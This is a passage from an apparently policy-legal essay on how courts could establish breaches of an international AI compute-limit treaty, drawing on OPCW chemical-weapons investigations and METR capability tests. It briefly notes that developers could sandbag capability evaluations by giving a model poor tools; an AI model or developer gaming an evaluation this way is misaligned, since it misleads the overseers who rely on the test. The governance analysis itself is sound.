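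Corroboration needs the same care here as in the Congo case. The grid operator's figures, the electricity bill and a newspaper story about the site's power use may all come from one meter. Chip sales are a separate source, but they often show who bought the chips rather than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them but identified facilities housing only 15 per cent of the total. An inquiry that inferred from a company's purchases that one building held 100,000 chips would need other evidence that they were there.

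In the Myanmar case, Christopher Staker could argue that Myanmar had no duty to let the FFM in. Under the draft treaty, a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours once the Council calls for an inspection, so a refusal would itself be a breach, whatever had happened inside. But the state would be breaching its duty to give access, and the applicant would still have to prove the training run.

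### What the limit would actually prohibit

Showing that a developer exceeded a compute limit doesn't require proof of what the developer intended, so it avoids the hardest part of the problem that defeated most of Ukraine's claims over Crimea. There would still be legal questions that nobody could settle by measurement.

Two governments could agree on how much computing a developer used and still disagree about whether it exceeded a treaty's limit, because they may differ on which computing counts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records disagreement over whether a limit should cover only the initial training or also later training and the use of the finished model. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations, and a developer uses 8 × 10^25 for initial training and 4 × 10^25 for further training. The developer is over the limit if the treaty counts both and under it if the treaty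 counts only the initial training.

The parties could have a similar dispute over the number of training runs. A site might use 2.5 × 10^26 operations in three months on five separate models, none of which comes near the limit. The draft treaty counts a large search, in which a developer trains many versions of a model to find the best settings, as a training run. The applicant would therefore say that the five models were part of one search, and the respondent would say that they were separate projects. The judges would need the code and the developer's plans to decide, because power data would not show which was true.

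Even the unit is open to dispute. Many chips perform operations on shorter, less precise numbers about twice as fast as on longer ones. The draft counts either the total number of operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. If the chips in the example had used the shorter numbers, that rule could double every figure in the estimate.

The state's responsibility should be easier to establish than in the Bosnia case. Each government promises not to "permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the limits, so an applicant would not have to show that officials directed a private company. A government might argue that it cannot permit what it doesn't know about. Its defence would be stronger if the technical body had exempted the run, as the draft allows for work such as medical technology.

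### The chemical weapons team

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has published technical findings based on reasonable grounds since 2020. Its member states decided in June 2018 to have it identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and its Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later. The team's first report (OPCW, 2020) covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. According to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a member state of using chemical weapons.

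The team's best-known report concerns Douma, near Damascus, where an attack on 7 April 2018 killed 43 people. The OPCW (2023) found that a cylinder hit the roof of a three-storey building, ruptured and rapidly released chlorine inside. A second cylinder broke into an empty apartment nearby and leaked slowly. Al-Monitor (2023) lists the evidence as 70 environmental and biomedical samples, 66 witness statements, satellite images, and computer models of how the gas spread and the cylinders fell. The team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force was responsible.

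The Douma evidence is strong mainly because it came from different kinds of sources. A witness who lied about the smell of chlorine could not have changed the samples or the cylinder's path. A finding about a training run would be similarly strong if power readings, chip registers and the model all led to the same figure.

The report also shows the limits of technical evidence. A trajectory model can indicate that a cylinder fell from the air, but investigators still have to establish whose aircraft dropped it. In its report on an attack at Kafr Zeita, the OPCW (2026) named the air base from which the helicopter had taken off and the unit that controlled it. An AI inquiry would similarly have to link a building's heavy electricity use to a particular developer's training run.

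Syria said that rebels and emergency workers had staged the scene at Douma with bodies brought from elsewhere, or alternatively that a strike had hit an Islamist chemical weapons factory. According to the Bangkok Post, the team investigated these accounts but could not obtain concrete information to support them, and it regretted that Syria had refused it further access to the site. An inquiry into a training run should likewise investigate the developer's account, for instance by checking whether there were enough users to explain the chips' workload.

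The team's findings have gone mainly to political bodies. The Ltamenah report went to the OPCW's Executive Council, and the organisation's head presented the Douma report to the Security Council, according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*. The team's work is a good model for producing a technical finding, but it doesn't show that the ICJ would accept one as proof of a breach. The work was also slow, with the Ltamenah report appearing three years after the attacks. An AI developer could complete dozens of training runs in that time.

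### If the trigger were a capability

Computing is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are what people fear. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Their draft does contain one capability trigger, under which the technical body may pause a monitored run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". A court would find that phrase very hard to apply.

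A treaty could try to be more exact by using a test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model can complete it half the time. Suppose a treaty required a halt at 16 hours. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind its original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, so they could not reliably show whether a model had reached 16. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

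If the test's tasks were revised, an applicant would rely on the new tasks and the respondent on the old ones. A treaty could prevent this by naming one fixed set, but then the test would stop working once models could do nearly every task in it, and developers could train for it. If inspectors could update the tasks instead, a model could cross the threshold because the test had changed. When METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in an earlier revision, its estimates of the rate of progress rose considerably, according to the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*.

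The test also involves choices that a lawyer could challenge. A model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time will manage only shorter ones if the treaty requires an 80% success rate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises reliance on METR's results, partly because the tasks are unrealistic. They are also mainly software tasks, so a good score shows little about whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen. And a developer who wants to stay below the limit has an incentive to give the model poor tools during the test.

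Results also date quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested in April that METR's well-known chart of time horizons might soon be obsolete. METR's November report found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that pace a six-month-old figure for the best available model would be too low by a factor of about three. This matters less in a dispute about what one model could do on one date, since later models don't change that. But better tools may get more out of the same model, so a finding that it was below the limit in March could look wrong by September.

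More access would remove nearly all the uncertainty in the compute example. It would do much less for a capability finding, because two teams with complete access to the same model can still disagree about which test is right. A compute limit is therefore the better trigger for a court, but it has a serious weakness as a safety measure. Training methods improve, so a run of a given size produces a more capable model each year. A treaty body would have to keep lowering the limit, and a court would have to apply the limit in force when the run took place.

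### Should the accused state have to explain?

When inspectors report reasonable grounds and the accused government holds the records that would settle the matter, a treaty could require the government to explain itself. The applicant would keep the burden of proof, but the court would count the government's silence against it.

The main argument for this rule is that the state hosting the data centre can get evidence that a foreign government can't. It can order the developer to hand over its job logs, and if the run was legal, the logs will usually show it. *Corfu Channel* already allows more liberal inferences when the other side controls the evidence. Outside court, arms control treaties go further. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification, and the AI draft gives it five.

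Speed is another argument for accepting a reasonable-grounds finding. A commission on Myanmar could do useful work years after the killings, but a treaty meant to prevent the creation of a dangerous model has failed if the explanation comes after training ends.

The first objection to relying on reasonable-grounds findings is that most of them could be false alarms. Suppose inspectors look at 50 sites, five of which are over the limit, and their method flags 80 per cent of the sites over the limit and 20 per cent of the compliant ones. They will report reasonable grounds about four sites over the limit and nine compliant ones, so most of the governments that had to explain themselves would have done nothing wrong.

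To explain themselves, accused states might have to reveal job logs and training code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets, or information about military work done in some data centres. A rival might make accusations mainly to obtain this information. The draft treaty limits this risk by capping inspections at 20 a year in each country and by forbidding inspectors to remove data from a site where they are approving a run. But it provides that everything its technical body receives goes to the American and Chinese governments. A state may also be unable to disprove an accusation, because it can show what one data centre did but can hardly show that no hidden one exists.

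The strongest reason for caution is that a failure to explain could be used to justify military action. Under the draft, unauthorised training above the limit counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, and credible evidence of such an attempt can justify military action. If a failure to explain counted as credible evidence, a finding with a one in five chance of being wrong could lead, through two presumptions, to an air strike.

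A duty to explain seems fair if it is narrow and grows with the evidence. In the example, the original finding should oblige the state only to let inspectors examine the power and network records, in a closed session if necessary. If those records showed that all 100,000 chips had worked on one run for 80 days, the run could have stayed under 10^26 operations only if the chips had averaged less than about 14.5 per cent of their top speed. That is possible but unlikely for hardware worth $3 billion, and inspectors could check it immediately in the developer's logs. If the state still refused to produce the logs, a court could reasonably infer that the chips had run at an ordinary speed and find a breach.

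The court should draw an inference only about what the missing record would have shown. A refusal to show the logs can help settle how fast the chips ran, because the inspectors have already established everything else. The refusal can't establish that the chips were in the building, and an applicant who has proved neither the number of chips nor the length of the run should lose, however uncooperative the other side has been.
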